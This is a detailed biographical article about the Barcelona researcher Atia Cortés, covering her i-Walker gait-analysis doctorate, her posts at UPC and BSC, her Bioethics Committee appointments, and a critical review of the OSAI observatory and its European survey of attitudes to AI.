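# Atia Cortés: from assistive technology at UPC to AI ethics at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center

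## Her training and posts in the public record

Atia Cortés Martínez, whose first name also appears as Àtia, is a computer engineer in Barcelona who trained in artificial intelligence (AI) and now studies its ethical and social aspects, largely in health. She began at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC), working on technology for people who have trouble walking, and later joined the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC). Since 2022 she has also sat on the Spanish Bioethics Committee, an independent body that advises on the ethics of biomedicine and the health sciences.

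Her public biographies are short and share much of their wording, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. The firmer dates in her career come from a thesis record, the address on a paper and two ministerial orders.

### Degrees and teaching at UPC

Cortés took her master's degree and doctorate, both in AI, at UPC, which describes itself as a public university of engineering, architecture, science and technology. Her profile on the Comité de Bioética de España's website, *Doña Atia Cortés Martínez*, begins with the Spanish for "computer engineer". Her engineering degree may also be from UPC, but the sentence links the university only to the two later degrees. The committee gives no year for the engineering degree or the master's.

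Cortés defended her doctoral thesis on 20 July 2018, according to the repository Tesis en Red. The thesis was about the i-Walker, a robotic walking frame that measures how its user walks. The repository lists twenty theses from UPC's doctoral programme in AI with defence dates between April 2015 and October 2018, and hers is the only one whose title names a physical machine. But other students in the programme also worked on medicine, studying proteins that matter for drug research, the diagnosis of brain tumours from magnetic resonance data, and rehabilitation after brain injury.

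The catalogue entry for a conference paper from the walker research, *An approach to gait analysis from human-rollator interaction* (Cortés Martínez, Ojeda and colleagues, 2018), credits UPC's computer science department and its department of systems engineering, automation and industrial computing. It also credits two research groups, one in knowledge engineering and machine learning and the other in intelligent robotics. The entry does not show which of the four authors belonged to which group.

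She had probably been in the field for years by then. In its profile *Atia Cortés*, dated 20 July 2023, the Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona (CCCB) says she had researched AI in health and assistive technology for more than a decade and had turned to ethical and social questions "in recent years". The centre gives no starting year, but a decade of research by that date would have begun by 2013, five years before the defence. The Bioethics Committee adds that she worked on several research projects with European Union or national funding.

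Her teaching also began before the doctorate. From 2017 to 2020 she was a *profesora asociada* at UPC, teaching in the undergraduate computing degree and the master's programme in AI. In an English biography for a panel she moderated, Barcelona Supercomputing Center translates this title literally as "associate professor", which will mislead anyone who knows the American title. An American associate professor normally has a full-time post one rank below full professor, often with tenure, while the Spanish post is usually a part-time teaching contract. Spain's university law of 2001, Ley Orgánica 6/2001, in force throughout her time in the post, made the contract temporary and part-time and reserved it for specialists who could show that they practised their profession outside the university. The aim was to bring their professional experience into the classroom.

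In practice, universities also gave such contracts to young academics who had little other work, so the job title alone doesn't show what else Cortés was doing in 2017. Her biographies don't give her hours or contract terms, but they indicate that she taught for about three years, starting while she was still a doctoral student.

### The move to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center

BSC is Spain's national supercomputing centre and houses MareNostrum, one of the most powerful computers in Europe. It runs the machine for other scientists and also does its own research in computer science and in fields that depend on heavy computation, such as the life and earth sciences. That research role is why a specialist in walking aids and AI ethics could work there.

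None of her biographies says when she joined BSC. The earliest firm evidence that she was there is *Progressing Towards Responsible AI* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and Schacht, August 2020), which gives her a BSC affiliation and e-mail address. She had therefore joined by that month, and may have arrived well before. Her co-authors were at Ca' Foscari University of Venice and the British firm QuantumBlack.

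Cortés may have held the UPC and BSC posts at the same time, or she may have gone straight from one to the other. The Bioethics Committee gives only years for the UPC post, so it could have ended at any time in 2020. An overlap would be unremarkable, since a *profesora asociada* was expected by law to have a job elsewhere.

The 2020 paper also marks a change of subject. It came out of her work on a European observatory of AI and society, and it is about how to judge progress in AI once accuracy on a test is no longer enough. Scantamburlo and colleagues use the abbreviation ELSEC for the ethical, legal, socio-economic and cultural aspects of AI, a term that recurs in Cortés's later biographies. The label is deliberately wider than "AI ethics" and covers privacy, fairness, and AI's effect on work and the economy. The paper's examples of cultural aspects include how European citizens see AI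 and how artists use or portray it.

The wording varies a little between sources, but the field is the same. The paper's abstract uses "ethical, legal, social, economic and cultural". The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) profile of one of Cortés's BSC colleagues, *Dr. Sofía Trejo*, gives the same abbreviation after "ethical, sociopolitical, economic, and cultural", which has no word for the L. CCCB names biomedicine and self-driving cars as the areas in which Cortés has studied these questions.

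### Her unit and title at BSC

The CCCB profile of July 2023 is the earliest firmly dated biography to name Cortés's unit. It lists her as a researcher in the Social Link Analytics Unit of BSC's Life Sciences Department. The unit works on misinformation, AI ethics and the social impact of scientific projects, according to *Maria José Rementeria*, CCCB's profile of the unit's leader. Rementeria has a physics degree and came to BSC from industry, having worked for Telefónica, the European Space Agency and Airbus's Spanish predecessor.

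Rementeria also leads Bioinfo4Women, a BSC programme that promotes women's careers in science and studies sex and gender bias in health research. Cortés was on its executive board by July 2023. Most of her later work is on the two subjects that the unit and the programme cover between them, AI ethics and bias in health.

BSC's own documents agree with CCCB about Cortés's unit and also give her grade. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *SORS/WomenInBSC*, a seminar notice that was online by July 2024, lists her as host with the title "Social Link Analytics Recognized Researcher, Life Sciences". The center's undated staff list, which survives in a copy from November 2025, gives her the same grade. The others on the list are Rementeria, who is team leader, two research engineers and two visitors, so Cortés is the only person on it with the title of researcher.

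"Recognised researcher" is a career stage rather than an honour. It is the second of four stages in the European Commission's framework for research careers and covers people who have a doctorate but do not yet work with full independence, so it is compatible with "postdoctoral researcher", the description that the Bioethics Committee prefers.

The most recent dated description of Cortés comes from the committee. Comité de Bioética de España's *Memoria anual de actividades 2025* (2026), published in May 2026, describes her as "currently" a postdoctoral researcher at BSC and a member of the Bioinfo4Women board. That description may be out of date, because it matches word for word her entry in the committee's *Memoria anual de actividades 2022* (2023) and is therefore at least two and a half years older than the 2025 report.

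The lack of any change to Cortés's entry is weak evidence that she was still at BSC. The committee did update other entries in the newer report, where the public health specialist Carme Borrell has left the Barcelona public health agency, as of August 2025, and the psychiatrist Leonor Ruiz Sicilia has retired. But such revisions usually depend on members sending in their news, and a member would be unlikely to report a move from one BSC group to another.

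Such a move is possible because BSC now has a group named after her field. The duties in BSC's vacancy for a *Trustworthy AI Specialist*, which had a closing date of 28 February 2026, include working closely with "the ELSEC AI group". That post was in the Computer Sciences Department, whereas Social Link Analytics belongs to Life Sciences. The group's members are not named in the vacancy, and an interest in the subject doesn't prove membership. Trejo, who uses the same label, was in Computer Sciences when Cortés, then in Life Sciences, hosted her seminar. The evidence shows only that Cortés was a postdoctoral researcher at BSC, according to the committee's report of May 2026, and a recognised researcher in Social Link Analytics, according to a November 2025 copy of BSC's staff list.

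### The Spanish Bioethics Committee

Her public appointment is much better documented than her employment. The Comité de Bioética de España operates under a 2007 law on biomedical research and is administratively part of the Ministry of Health. The health minister appointed Cortés and eleven others to the committee on 26 July 2022, in Ministerio de Sanidad's *Orden SND/729/2022, de 26 de julio* (2022). Spain's regional governments had proposed six of the twelve and the central government the other six. Cortés was the only nominee of the Ministry of Industry, Commerce and Tourism, which is an unusual route onto a bioethics committee, though less unusual for an engineer.

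That year Comité de Bioética de España (2022) announced that its members included experts in data science, nursing and paediatrics for the first time. The headline doesn't name them, but the data science expert is almost certainly Cortés, because the members' biographies show that she is the only one of the twelve with a degree in computing. Most of the others come from medicine, law or philosophy. According to CCCB, she was also appointed that year to the ethics and scientific integrity commission of IMPaCT, a Spanish precision medicine programme.

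On 10 September 2024, Cortés became one of the five ordinary members of the committee's standing commission, whom the committee elects from its members to serve for two years alongside the president. When the first four-year committee terms ran out, the health minister reappointed four members for four years and six, including Cortés, for two, in Ministerio de Sanidad's *Orden SND/765/2026, de 16 de julio* (2026). Two members left. The order gives no reason for the different term lengths. Her new term took effect on 30 July 2026 and runs until the summer of 2028.

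## Doctoral experiments: measuring gait with a robotic walker

Falls affect 30 to 40% of people aged 65 and over who live in the community and half of those in nursing homes, according to *Reducing Fall Risk with Combined Motor and Cognitive Training in Elderly Fallers* (Barban, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2017). The cause is clear in only about 15% of cases. People who are afraid of falling tend to walk too cautiously, which can itself cause a fall.

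Some warning signs appear in a person's gait, or manner of walking. Speed is the simplest to measure. Clinicians time a patient over ten metres with a stopwatch, and a speed below 0.6 metres per second suggests a high risk of falling. Finer measurements, such as the length and duration of each stride, usually need body-worn sensors or a room with cameras. Either way, the clinician sees a few minutes of walking on one day.

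The survey *Can smart rollators be used for gait monitoring and fall prevention?* raises the possibility of measuring people through a walking aid they already use, so that daily readings can supplement an assessment that usually happens only once. A rollator is a wheeled walking frame, and a smart rollator also has sensors and sometimes motors. Cortés studied one of these, the i-Walker, for her doctorate, but she tested it in hospital and care-centre corridors rather than in people's daily lives.

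### The i-Walker

A team at UPC, working with clinicians in Rome, had described the robotic walker in print by 2008, before Cortés began her research on it. UPC's *Research on the use of a robotic walker for diagnosis and rehabilitation*, a master's thesis proposal from 2009–10, outlined work much like what she later did. It called for a student to collect the walker's sensor readings, study how the forces related to gait and then apply AI methods to the data.

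*Spatio-Temporal Gait Analysis Based on Human-Smart Rollator Interaction* (Cortés, Martínez and Béjar, 2019) describes the version Cortés used, which was built from an ordinary four-wheeled rollator. Force sensors in the handles record how hard each hand pushes forward, leans down and presses sideways. Encoders measure the wheels' rotation, which the software uses to calculate distance, speed and path. A box under the seat holds a small computer and sensors for movement and tilt. Motors in the rear wheels can help the user move, and the walker brakes on downhill slopes and stops when the user lets go.

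The 2008 accounts also describe agent-based control software, in which separate programs handle parts of a job and coordinate with each other. Cortés's published experiments did not use this software. In the 2019 study, the walker was used only for sensing, and its motors gave no help. In her other papers, she and her co-authors applied machine learning to the recorded signals.

### The fall-prevention project

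Most of the people in her data came from I-DONT-FALL, an EU-funded project to test technology for detecting falls and preventing injuries. The project started in April 2012, according to *High tech help for elderly to prevent falls*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research results service. The project's final medical evaluation, I-DONT-FALL (2015), gives the pilot dates as December 2013 to August 2015.

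The project's main trial used the i-Walker as exercise equipment. Barban and colleagues enrolled 496 people aged 65 or over in Italy, Greece, Spain and Serbia, all of whom had fallen in the past year or scored poorly on a test of balance and gait. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, each with 24 one-hour sessions over three months. One group did balance and walking exercises with the i-Walker, another did attention and planning exercises on a touch screen, and a third split each session between the two. The control group typed names, addresses and numbers into the same touch-screen system.

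The clearest effect on mobility was on fear of falling, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire scored from 16 to 64, where higher means more afraid. These are the average scores for the 481 people in the final analysis:

| Group | People | Before | After training | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Walker exercises | 119 | 30.0 | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| i-Walker and touch-screen exercises | 121 | 32.0 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
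| Touch-screen exercises | 118 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 29.3 |
| Data entry (control) | 123 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 30.3 |

The two i-Walker groups improved significantly, but only by a point or two, and much of the gain had gone three months later. Balance and gait scores rose in all four groups, including the control group, with no significant difference between them. The trial can't show whether the robot helped, because nobody did the same exercises with an ordinary rollator. Its outcomes were scores on tests and questionnaires, so it also doesn't show whether anyone fell less often. *Overground walking training with the i-Walker*, by Morone, Annicchiarico and colleagues, is somewhat more encouraging. It reports a smaller trial with 44 stroke patients and concludes that training with the walker improved balance.

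Cortés was one of 29 authors on the I-DONT-FALL trial, three of them from UPC's knowledge engineering group. She was also first author of a 2015 conference paper on the project's fall-prevention protocol. For her own research, she used recordings of participants walking with the i-Walker to study what could be learned about their gait from the handles.

### From handlebar forces to strides

Her method depends on a habit of the body. People sway a little as they walk, and with a rollator the sway comes with a push from one arm and then the other. When the push from the right hand rises, the push from the left generally falls. Cortés and her co-authors therefore subtract one from the other:

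FxDiff = rhfx − lhfx

Here rhfx and lhfx are the forward pushes of the right and left hands, in newtons. A positive peak in FxDiff marks a step with the right foot, and a negative peak marks a step with the left. A stride is the interval between two steps of the same foot.

The i-Walker takes a reading every tenth of a second. For a ten-metre walk, the researchers discard the first and last two metres, where people speed up and slow down, and compute FxDiff for the rest. They then look for peaks with a standard function in the programming environment MATLAB and filter them, because not every peak is a step. The first version of the method, described in *Using the i-walker as a measurement tool for walking behaviour analysis* (Cortés, Martínez and Béjar, 2016), kept only peaks that stood out enough in force. The 2019 version instead requires a minimum walked distance between strides, which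 depends on the person's average speed.

Each remaining peak has a time and a distance, and the other measures are calculated from these by subtraction and averaging. In an invented example, a woman covers the middle six metres in 12 seconds. At one moment she pushes with 8 newtons of force with her right hand and 3 with her left, so FxDiff is +5 and she is stepping with her right foot. Her first three right-foot peaks come at 1.0, 2.4 and 4.0 seconds, when the wheels have covered 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0 metres. A small extra bump at 0.6 metres would be too close to the first peak to count.

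Her first stride therefore takes 1.4 seconds and covers 0.7 metres, and her second takes 1.6 seconds and covers 0.8 metres. If she continues this pattern, she takes eight strides in all. Cadence is the number of strides divided by the walking time in seconds, multiplied by 60, which gives 40 strides a minute. Her speed is 0.5 metres per second, below the 0.6 threshold. The researchers also calculate the standard deviation of stride time and length to measure how regular the walk is.

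Regularity is the hardest of these to measure at ten readings a second. Each peak can be off by up to 0.05 seconds, so the time measured for a single stride can be off by up to 0.1 seconds. This error matters little for an average over many strides, but healthy adults' stride times usually vary by only a few hundredths of a second, and the i-Walker could not detect variation that small at this setting.

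Cortés and her co-authors added two measures of how well people steer. Laterality is the area between the path walked and a straight line to the intended end point, which they get by adding up the sideways error over each small advance:

Laterality = Σ |y| · Δx

Directivity is the same sum, measured from the straight line that best fits the person's path. In another invented case, someone who drifts steadily to the left and ends 0.6 metres off after six metres has a laterality of 1.8 square metres and a directivity of zero. A high directivity means the person weaves or changes course.

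### What the walks showed

The 2019 study pooled two groups of frail older people, 85 from the main I-DONT-FALL pilots (mean age 83) and about 60 from a care centre in Madrid (mean age 88). They walked ten metres, which gave 285 recordings after exclusions. A third group of 41 residents and workers at a care centre in Barcelona, some in their twenties, walked up and down a 40-metre corridor for three minutes. The researchers cut out the turns and treated each straight stretch as a separate recording, 153 in all.

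Cortés and colleagues compared people by walking speed and by risk of falling, measured with the Tinetti scale, a clinical score for balance and gait. In the frail group, low-risk people had the shortest stride times, and stride time varied more as risk increased. High-risk people also took shorter strides. They concluded that the method can identify people at higher risk of falling.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The study did not follow people to see who fell later, and it gives no rate of correct and incorrect classifications. Some of the agreement is also guaranteed, because speed is stride length divided by stride time, so groups sorted by speed must differ in at least one of the two. The results do show that handlebar forces carry information about gait that fits a clinician's score, which is useful in a device that needs no cameras.

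The steering results were unexpected. Most people who kept close to the straight line were slow walkers at high risk of falling, while the fast, low-risk group had the largest share of poor steerers. The researchers suggest that faster walkers push harder, which exaggerates any imbalance between their hands. The people who weaved most were cautious walkers who paused after each step to shift their weight. Both explanations are plausible, but a measure on which healthy people can do worse than frail ones is little use alone as a warning sign. The researchers called for longer testing.

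Some of the stride times also look wrong. In the Barcelona group the averages ran from 2 to 4 seconds, although 16 people there walked faster than one metre per second. At that speed a two-second stride would be more than two metres long, and an ordinary adult stride is about 1.4 metres. The method probably missed steps in the fitter walkers and counted two strides as one. This would also explain why the stride length of healthy participants varied by up to a metre, which the researchers attributed partly to fatigue. In the frail group the averages went as low as 0.5 seconds, or four steps a second, which is as fast as a sprinter's steps, so the method probably counted extra steps there.

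### When the force signal fails

An earlier test of the i-Walker would lead one to expect errors of this kind. Ballesteros, Urdiales and colleagues (*On Gait Analysis Estimation Errors Using Force Sensors on a Smart Rollator*, 2016) studied 43 people, 31 with disabilities and 12 healthy, and compared the weight they put on each handle. Fourteen of them also walked on a treadmill with the i-Walker while cameras tracked markers on their heels, which gave an accurate record of every step. The test was not wholly independent of Cortés's research because her co-author Antonio Martínez was on both teams.

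The force method worked when the user leaned on the walker and shifted weight from one handle to the other. When the difference in force between the handles varied by more than 7 newtons, about the weight of 700 grams, errors in stride time, stride length, cadence and speed stayed below 10%. Below that level, the errors could be much larger. In one 20-second stretch from a healthy volunteer, the method detected four false steps.

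Of the people with more serious disabilities, 96% passed the 7-newton threshold, compared with 37.5% of those with minor ones and 67% of healthy volunteers pretending to need support. Ballesteros and colleagues observed that healthy people sometimes put more weight on the walker than disabled people did, but spread it evenly, as if pushing a trolley. They concluded that the method suits people who really need a rollator, and advised against using healthy volunteers to validate such devices.

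The 10% threshold is uncertain because only two of the 14 people on the treadmill had a disability. It also doesn't apply directly to Cortés's signal, since she compared how hard each hand pushed forward, while Ballesteros and colleagues compared the weight on each hand. Her method probably has the same weakness, though, because detecting steps from the difference between two hands will work poorly for anyone who uses both hands alike.

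This is a serious problem for comparisons between groups, because the size of the error depends on the user's condition, which is what the researchers are trying to measure. A fit person may seem to walk irregularly only because the walker has not detected their steps correctly. The results for the frail participants are therefore more credible than those for the Barcelona group, where most people had a low risk of falling. Cortés and her co-authors reached a similar view for a different reason. They noticed that people who had never used a rollator changed their walk when given one, and warned that this might lead to false classifications. They recommended leaving younger people out of future studies and suggested checking the method against a camera, which the 2019 study had not done.

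### Learning methods

The title of Cortés's thesis ends with the words "using learning methods and the i-Walker". The learning methods are easiest to see in two conference papers from 2018. Moreno Vázquez, Cortés and colleagues had already looked for patterns in the walker's data in *A methodology for pattern detection in gait behaviour using the i-Walker*.

Both 2018 papers adapt a method from text analysis called bag of words, which compares documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. To compare walks, a program cuts each walk's signal into short pieces, gives similar pieces the same label and counts the labels. It treats walks with similar counts as alike, so it can group them without anyone first marking which people are healthy.

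Cortés Martínez and colleagues tried this in two ways on 42 adults aged 22 to 94. These were almost certainly the Barcelona group, whose ages span the same range. In one approach, the researchers described the whole exercise. In the other, they first picked out the strides and sorted them into types by the shape of their FxDiff curve. The second approach is easier for a clinician to interpret, but any mistake in finding the strides carries over into its results.

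Ojeda, Cortés Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic classification of gait patterns using a smart rollator*, used a variant called BOSS, which makes each "word" from the main frequencies in a short window of the signal and so copes better with noise. They combined the sensor data with walking speed and reported that the resulting clusters could separate young people from geriatric patients. This is a fairly easy test, because speed alone would largely separate the two groups and the young people probably pushed the walker without leaning on it. It would be harder and more useful to predict which of two 85-year-olds will fall in the next year, and for that researchers would have to record many frail people and then track who falls.

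Smart-rollator gait measurement still seems to be mainly a research technique in 2026. *Walk-IT*, a 2022 paper on a cheap open-source rollator, describes commercial models as closed systems that are often expensive and not widely available. Wrist-worn trackers are a cheap alternative that many people already own. But their makers often calibrate them on younger adults, and they are less accurate for people who walk slowly with a cane or frame, the group for whom force sensors in the handles work best.

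## The European observatory and the survey of citizens

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. Researchers usually judge such a program by its accuracy, the share of new examples it gets right. In their 2020 paper, Scantamburlo and colleagues propose three remedies for the reliance on this one measure: working across disciplines, involving everyone with a stake in a system, and engaging with the public. Cortés pursued all three through a European observatory, whose largest study was a survey of 4,006 people.

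### The case against accuracy alone

The argument starts from the philosopher Larry Laudan's idea that a science progresses when it gets better at solving problems. Each field has its own test of a solution, such as a proof in logic or a cure in medicine. In machine learning the test is usually a benchmark, a shared set of data on which researchers compare their programs. By that test the field was progressing quickly, since the best programs' error rate in large trials of object recognition in images had fallen from 28% to 2.3%.

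Scantamburlo and colleagues draw on criticism of the tests themselves and on ethical criticism. Chris Drummond argued in 2006 that accuracy ignores how some mistakes are more serious than others, that researchers misread their statistical tests and that benchmark data may not resemble the real world. For example, if a disease affects one person in a hundred, a program that labels everybody healthy is 99% accurate but useless. The ethical criticism is that a system can do well on every technical measure and still discriminate, or make decisions that nobody can explain.

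The paper treats these two criticisms as one, but they need different answers. Better tests would satisfy Drummond, while whether unfairness counts against progress depends on what problem the system is supposed to solve. A program that correctly predicts which borrowers will repay has solved the bank's problem even if it treats some groups unfairly, but it has failed if the problem was to lend fairly. The argument therefore also needs the claim that the people affected should help decide what the problem is. That would be a good reason to involve stakeholders and the public, but the paper doesn't make it explicit.

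Scantamburlo and colleagues propose these remedies but did not compare teams to find out whether one with a lawyer and a sociologist builds a better system than one without them. As evidence of what they call an "ethical turn", they list 18 centres and projects that work on AI and society, which they found partly by searching Google. The list shows that interest was growing, but not that anyone had changed how they assess AI. Their stronger evidence comes from a 2019 trial of a European checklist for ethical AI, which included interviews with 50 companies and pointed to a need for more practical tools. They also sorted existing tools into five groups, from questionnaires to software that looks for bias, and judged them scattered, incomplete and often hard to use. These findings support their view that principles alone do little for engineers.

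### What the observatory did

BSC and a research centre at Ca' Foscari University of Venice set up the Observatory on Society and Artificial Intelligence (OSAI) in 2019. It was part of AI4EU, an EU-funded project to build an online platform for European AI. The project had €20 million in funding and 80 partners, according to a staff biography in AI4EU's *Working Groups*. The founders wanted OSAI to bring experts from different fields together on ELSEC questions and to explain those questions to the public, with something new to read every week.

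The University of Girona lists Cortés as "co-director" of OSAI. The observatory's own documents don't use that title, but they describe a similar role. In *Ethical Observatory Report*, a formal project report, Cortés and Scantamburlo (2021) say they lead the observatory's coordination, with support from four colleagues.

Much of OSAI's work concerned the trustworthy AI guidelines, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector*, summarise them. Trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and it should meet seven requirements:

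- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The guidelines are not binding. In July 2020 the expert group added a final checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), that organisations can use to assess their own systems.

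OSAI launched its working groups in November 2020. Their 23 members were all volunteers, and 15 came from outside AI4EU. One group designed the citizens' survey. The education group collected about 100 university courses dealing with AI ethics from 19 European countries, and the culture group held a workshop about AI and archives. A group called Piloting Trustworthy AI tested the official guidance on real cases. It applied ALTAI to a program that scores mortgage applicants at the Dutch bank de Volksbank, and a separate set of EU recommendations to a self-driving shuttle project at the Politecnico di Milano.

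These two case studies are the closest OSAI came to testing its ideas, but they were not outside audits. AI4EU's *The Culture of Trustworthy AI* (2021) lists an ethics specialist from de Volksbank and a researcher from the Politecnico among the group's members. Insiders can get access that outsiders would not, but they also have more reason to be lenient.

The same group surveyed experts on trustworthy AI. By the time of the project report, 254 people had responded, though only half had finished the questionnaire. In the preliminary results, 56% said they were familiar with the guidelines, and a fifth of those had used them. About half said stakeholders took part little or not at all. Use of the guidelines in the wider industry was probably lower, since people who answer a survey about trustworthy AI are likely to care about it.

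OSAI had more trouble engaging the public and companies. By October 2021 it had published 119 items: 56 articles, 26 summaries of other organisations' reports and 37 directory entries for centres and networks. Of these, 94 were about society and ethics, four about economics and one about gender. The team invited seven companies to answer questions about responsible innovation, and three did. Cortés and Scantamburlo acknowledged that the published content fell short of their expectations. Few people contributed unless the team asked them to, and moving the platform to a new version disrupted publishing in 2021. OSAI was more productive as a research group. The report lists eleven academic publications, including two still under review, and Cortés is an author of nine.

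Cortés and Scantamburlo mention a plan to keep the observatory going as a service, but there is little sign that this happened. Pelekis and colleagues say a follow-up project, DeployAI, would continue AI4EU's work on trustworthy AI, and do not mention a continuing observatory. The platform still has a page for the observatory, AI4EU's *The Observatory on Society and Artificial Intelligence*, but it is undated and gives only the observatory's aims, types of article and team. The platform's manual, AI-on-Demand Platform's *Platform Elements*, links to an OSAI page but describes no new work. The observatory probably stopped when AI4EU ended, or soon after.

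### How the survey worked

The survey outlasted the observatory. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) calls the questionnaire PAICE, short for "Perceptions on AI by the Citizens of Europe". Cortés is the second of seven authors. They released a preprint in May 2023, and the final article appeared in an IEEE journal in 2025. The figures here come from the version the journal accepted.

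Between 1 and 15 June 2021, an Italian market research firm emailed the questionnaire to members of an online panel in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden. About 500 people aged 18 to 75 answered in each country. The firm set quotas so that each national sample would match the population in gender, age group and area of residence.

The questionnaire opened with a short definition of AI as computer systems that perform tasks usually requiring intelligence. Its 14 main items, most of them on a five-point scale, covered awareness of AI, attitude to it and trust in it. The questionnaire also described two uses of AI: a program that screens job applicants' CVs and a smart meter that helps households save energy.

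In the preprint, Scantamburlo and colleagues described a "random stratified sample", but in the journal version they correctly called it a quota sample. In a random sample, everyone has a known chance of selection, so researchers can calculate a margin of error. A quota sample of panel volunteers can match the population in age and gender and still differ from it in other ways, such as interest in technology.

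### What people answered

About half of the respondents (49.5%) rated their knowledge of AI as low or non-existent, and 20.9% called it advanced or expert. Only 26.5% said they were often or always aware when they were using a product with AI. Two-thirds (65.6%) had heard of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but far fewer had heard of the trustworthy AI guidelines (28.3%) or the proposed AI Act (29.8%). Even those figures may be too high, because the Commission had published its proposal for the AI Act only six weeks earlier, and people often answer yes when a survey asks whether they have heard of something.

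Attitudes were much warmer. Overall, 63.4% approved of AI, 10.8% disapproved and the rest were indifferent. Approval varied by sector:

| Use of AI in | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | 67.0% | 9.9% |
| Environment | 66.6% | 8.1% |
| Manufacturing | 63.1% | 8.8% |
| Healthcare | 63.0% | 11.9% |
| Agriculture | 63.0% | 9.7% |
| Finance | 62.0% | 11.8% |
| Insurance | 60.7% | 10.7% |
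| Military | 57.7% | 15.7% |
| Transport | 54.4% | 16.6% |
| Human resources | 47.3% | 21.2% |

Fewer people felt comfortable with the CV screener (44.7%) than with the smart meter (58.3%), which fits the low score for human resources. The high score for law enforcement is more surprising, because police use of AI is among the most disputed in Europe. The question named only the sector, so some people may have thought of fraud detection and others of facial recognition in the street.

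Respondents rated how much they trusted various institutions to make sure that AI serves the public. Universities and research centres came first, with 67.0% trusting them somewhat or a lot. The share was 54.6% for technology companies, 53.0% for consumer associations, 52.9% for the EU, 47.7% for national governments and 35.1% for social media companies.

In the survey's chart, nearly equal shares of people considered transparent information from AI providers (76.5%), national laws (76.0%) and independent monitoring (75.3%) important for trust. Scantamburlo and colleagues present laws as the measure that most people considered important, but laws lead only in the share of "very important" answers, by less than a percentage point. The survey therefore doesn't show that Europeans want laws more than openness or oversight.

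More men than women rated their knowledge as low (55% against 43%), and fewer men approved of AI (59% against 68%). This is odd, because surveys about technology more often find the reverse, and an Italian study that Scantamburlo and colleagues cite found women more worried than men in every scenario. They do not explain the difference. The result may be real, but anyone relying on it should first check that the labels for men and women were not swapped.

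### Testing the questionnaire

The researchers used factor analysis to test whether their questions measured three separate things. This method identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If people who approve of AI in hospitals also tend to approve of it in farming and banking, a single general attitude may lie behind all three answers. Such a hidden influence is called a factor, and a question's loading is a score for how closely its answers follow that factor.

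The test had two stages. In the exploratory stage, the researchers analysed the answers of 2,450 people without specifying the factors in advance. They found three factors, which together accounted for 62% of the variation in the answers, and dropped questions with loadings below 0.50. In the confirmatory stage, they tested the same three-factor pattern on the answers of another 1,051 people, and it fitted well.

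The researchers describe those two groups as a split of the whole sample of 4,006, but the groups add up to only 3,501 people. The researchers excluded everyone who answered "I don't know" when asked how often they noticed AI in products. They give the number excluded as 501, which would leave 3,505, but also as 12.6% of the sample, which is 505 people and leaves exactly 3,501. So "501" is probably a misprint. The exclusion matters more than the misprint, because the researchers tested the questionnaire without the eighth of respondents who were least sure about AI.

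The factors are also narrower than their names suggest. "Awareness" combines seven questions about how widely Europe uses AI in particular sectors, and excludes people's ratings of their own knowledge. "Trust" covers trust in the EU, consumer associations and social media companies, but not in universities or national governments. Each factor comes from a single block of questions with the same wording and scale. People tend to answer such blocks consistently, so the questionnaire's layout may partly explain the three-factor pattern. The analysis supports using these 16 ratings as three scales, but it doesn't validate the other questions, including some behind the best-known results.

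### Is the approval uninformed?

Scantamburlo and colleagues see several contradictions in the answers. People approve of AI but say they know little about it. They want national laws but put little trust in national governments. 71.4% believe education would increase trust, but fewer (61%) would take a free course on AI. The researchers conclude that public approval is poorly informed, and recommend better training for science journalists, clearer official information and local events for people who take little part in the debate.

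Totals like these can't show that the same people hold both views. Only 20.3% actively distrusted their government on AI, and a third were neutral. Those who distrusted it could all be among the 24% who did not rate laws as important. Someone could also reasonably want a law because they don't trust those in charge.

The group results are a bigger problem for the claim about uninformed approval, because they suggest that people who feel they know little about AI are less keen on it. Among people under 35, 32% rated their knowledge as low and 70% approved of AI. Among those over 54, 63% rated it as low and 58% approved. Women claimed more knowledge than men and approved more. Approval also rose with education. But the survey recorded only what people thought they knew, so many of those who approve may still know little. A third of respondents (32.6%) picked calculators as a product that may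 contain AI, which suggests that many had only a vague idea of it.

Scantamburlo and colleagues report in the preprint that the share of respondents who said AI affected their daily lives rose from 53.4% at the start of the survey to 62.2% when the question was repeated at the end. They take this as a sign that the questionnaire made people think. It also shows that a few minutes of reading about AI can move an answer by nine points, as much as the gap between men and women on approval.

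### Who answered

The survey used an online panel, which leaves out people who rarely use the internet. Its respondents were also better educated than Europeans overall. Forty per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, while about 31% of Europeans had any tertiary education, including vocational courses, so the gap in bachelor's degrees is more than nine points. Because approval rises with education, the survey probably overstates how much Europeans approve.

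The size of this error may differ between countries, which weakens the comparison that the journal version added. Approval was close to 80% in Romania and Spain and below 50% in France. Scantamburlo and colleagues suggest that people in poorer countries with weaker digital skills welcome AI as an equaliser. But in their sample, the Spanish and Italians reported the strongest digital skills, and the French and Germans were the most likely to feel less competent. Some 80% of the Italian respondents rated their skills as intermediate or advanced, while official statistics for 2021 show that only 46% of Italians had at least basic skills. The two measures differ, but the gap suggests that the Italian panel was far from typical. Some of the enthusiasm in southern Europe may reflect who joins online panels there.

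Each of the eight countries supplied an eighth of the sample regardless of population, so the overall figures are not a European average either. Sweden had the same weight as Germany, which has about eight times as many people.

### Opinion since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 17 months after the survey. By the end of 2025, about 80% of people in nine European countries were familiar with it and 63% had tried it, according to *ChatGPT is Widely Known Across Europe*, a survey by the digital media monitoring group CEDMO. Of those who had used it, 83% found it useful.

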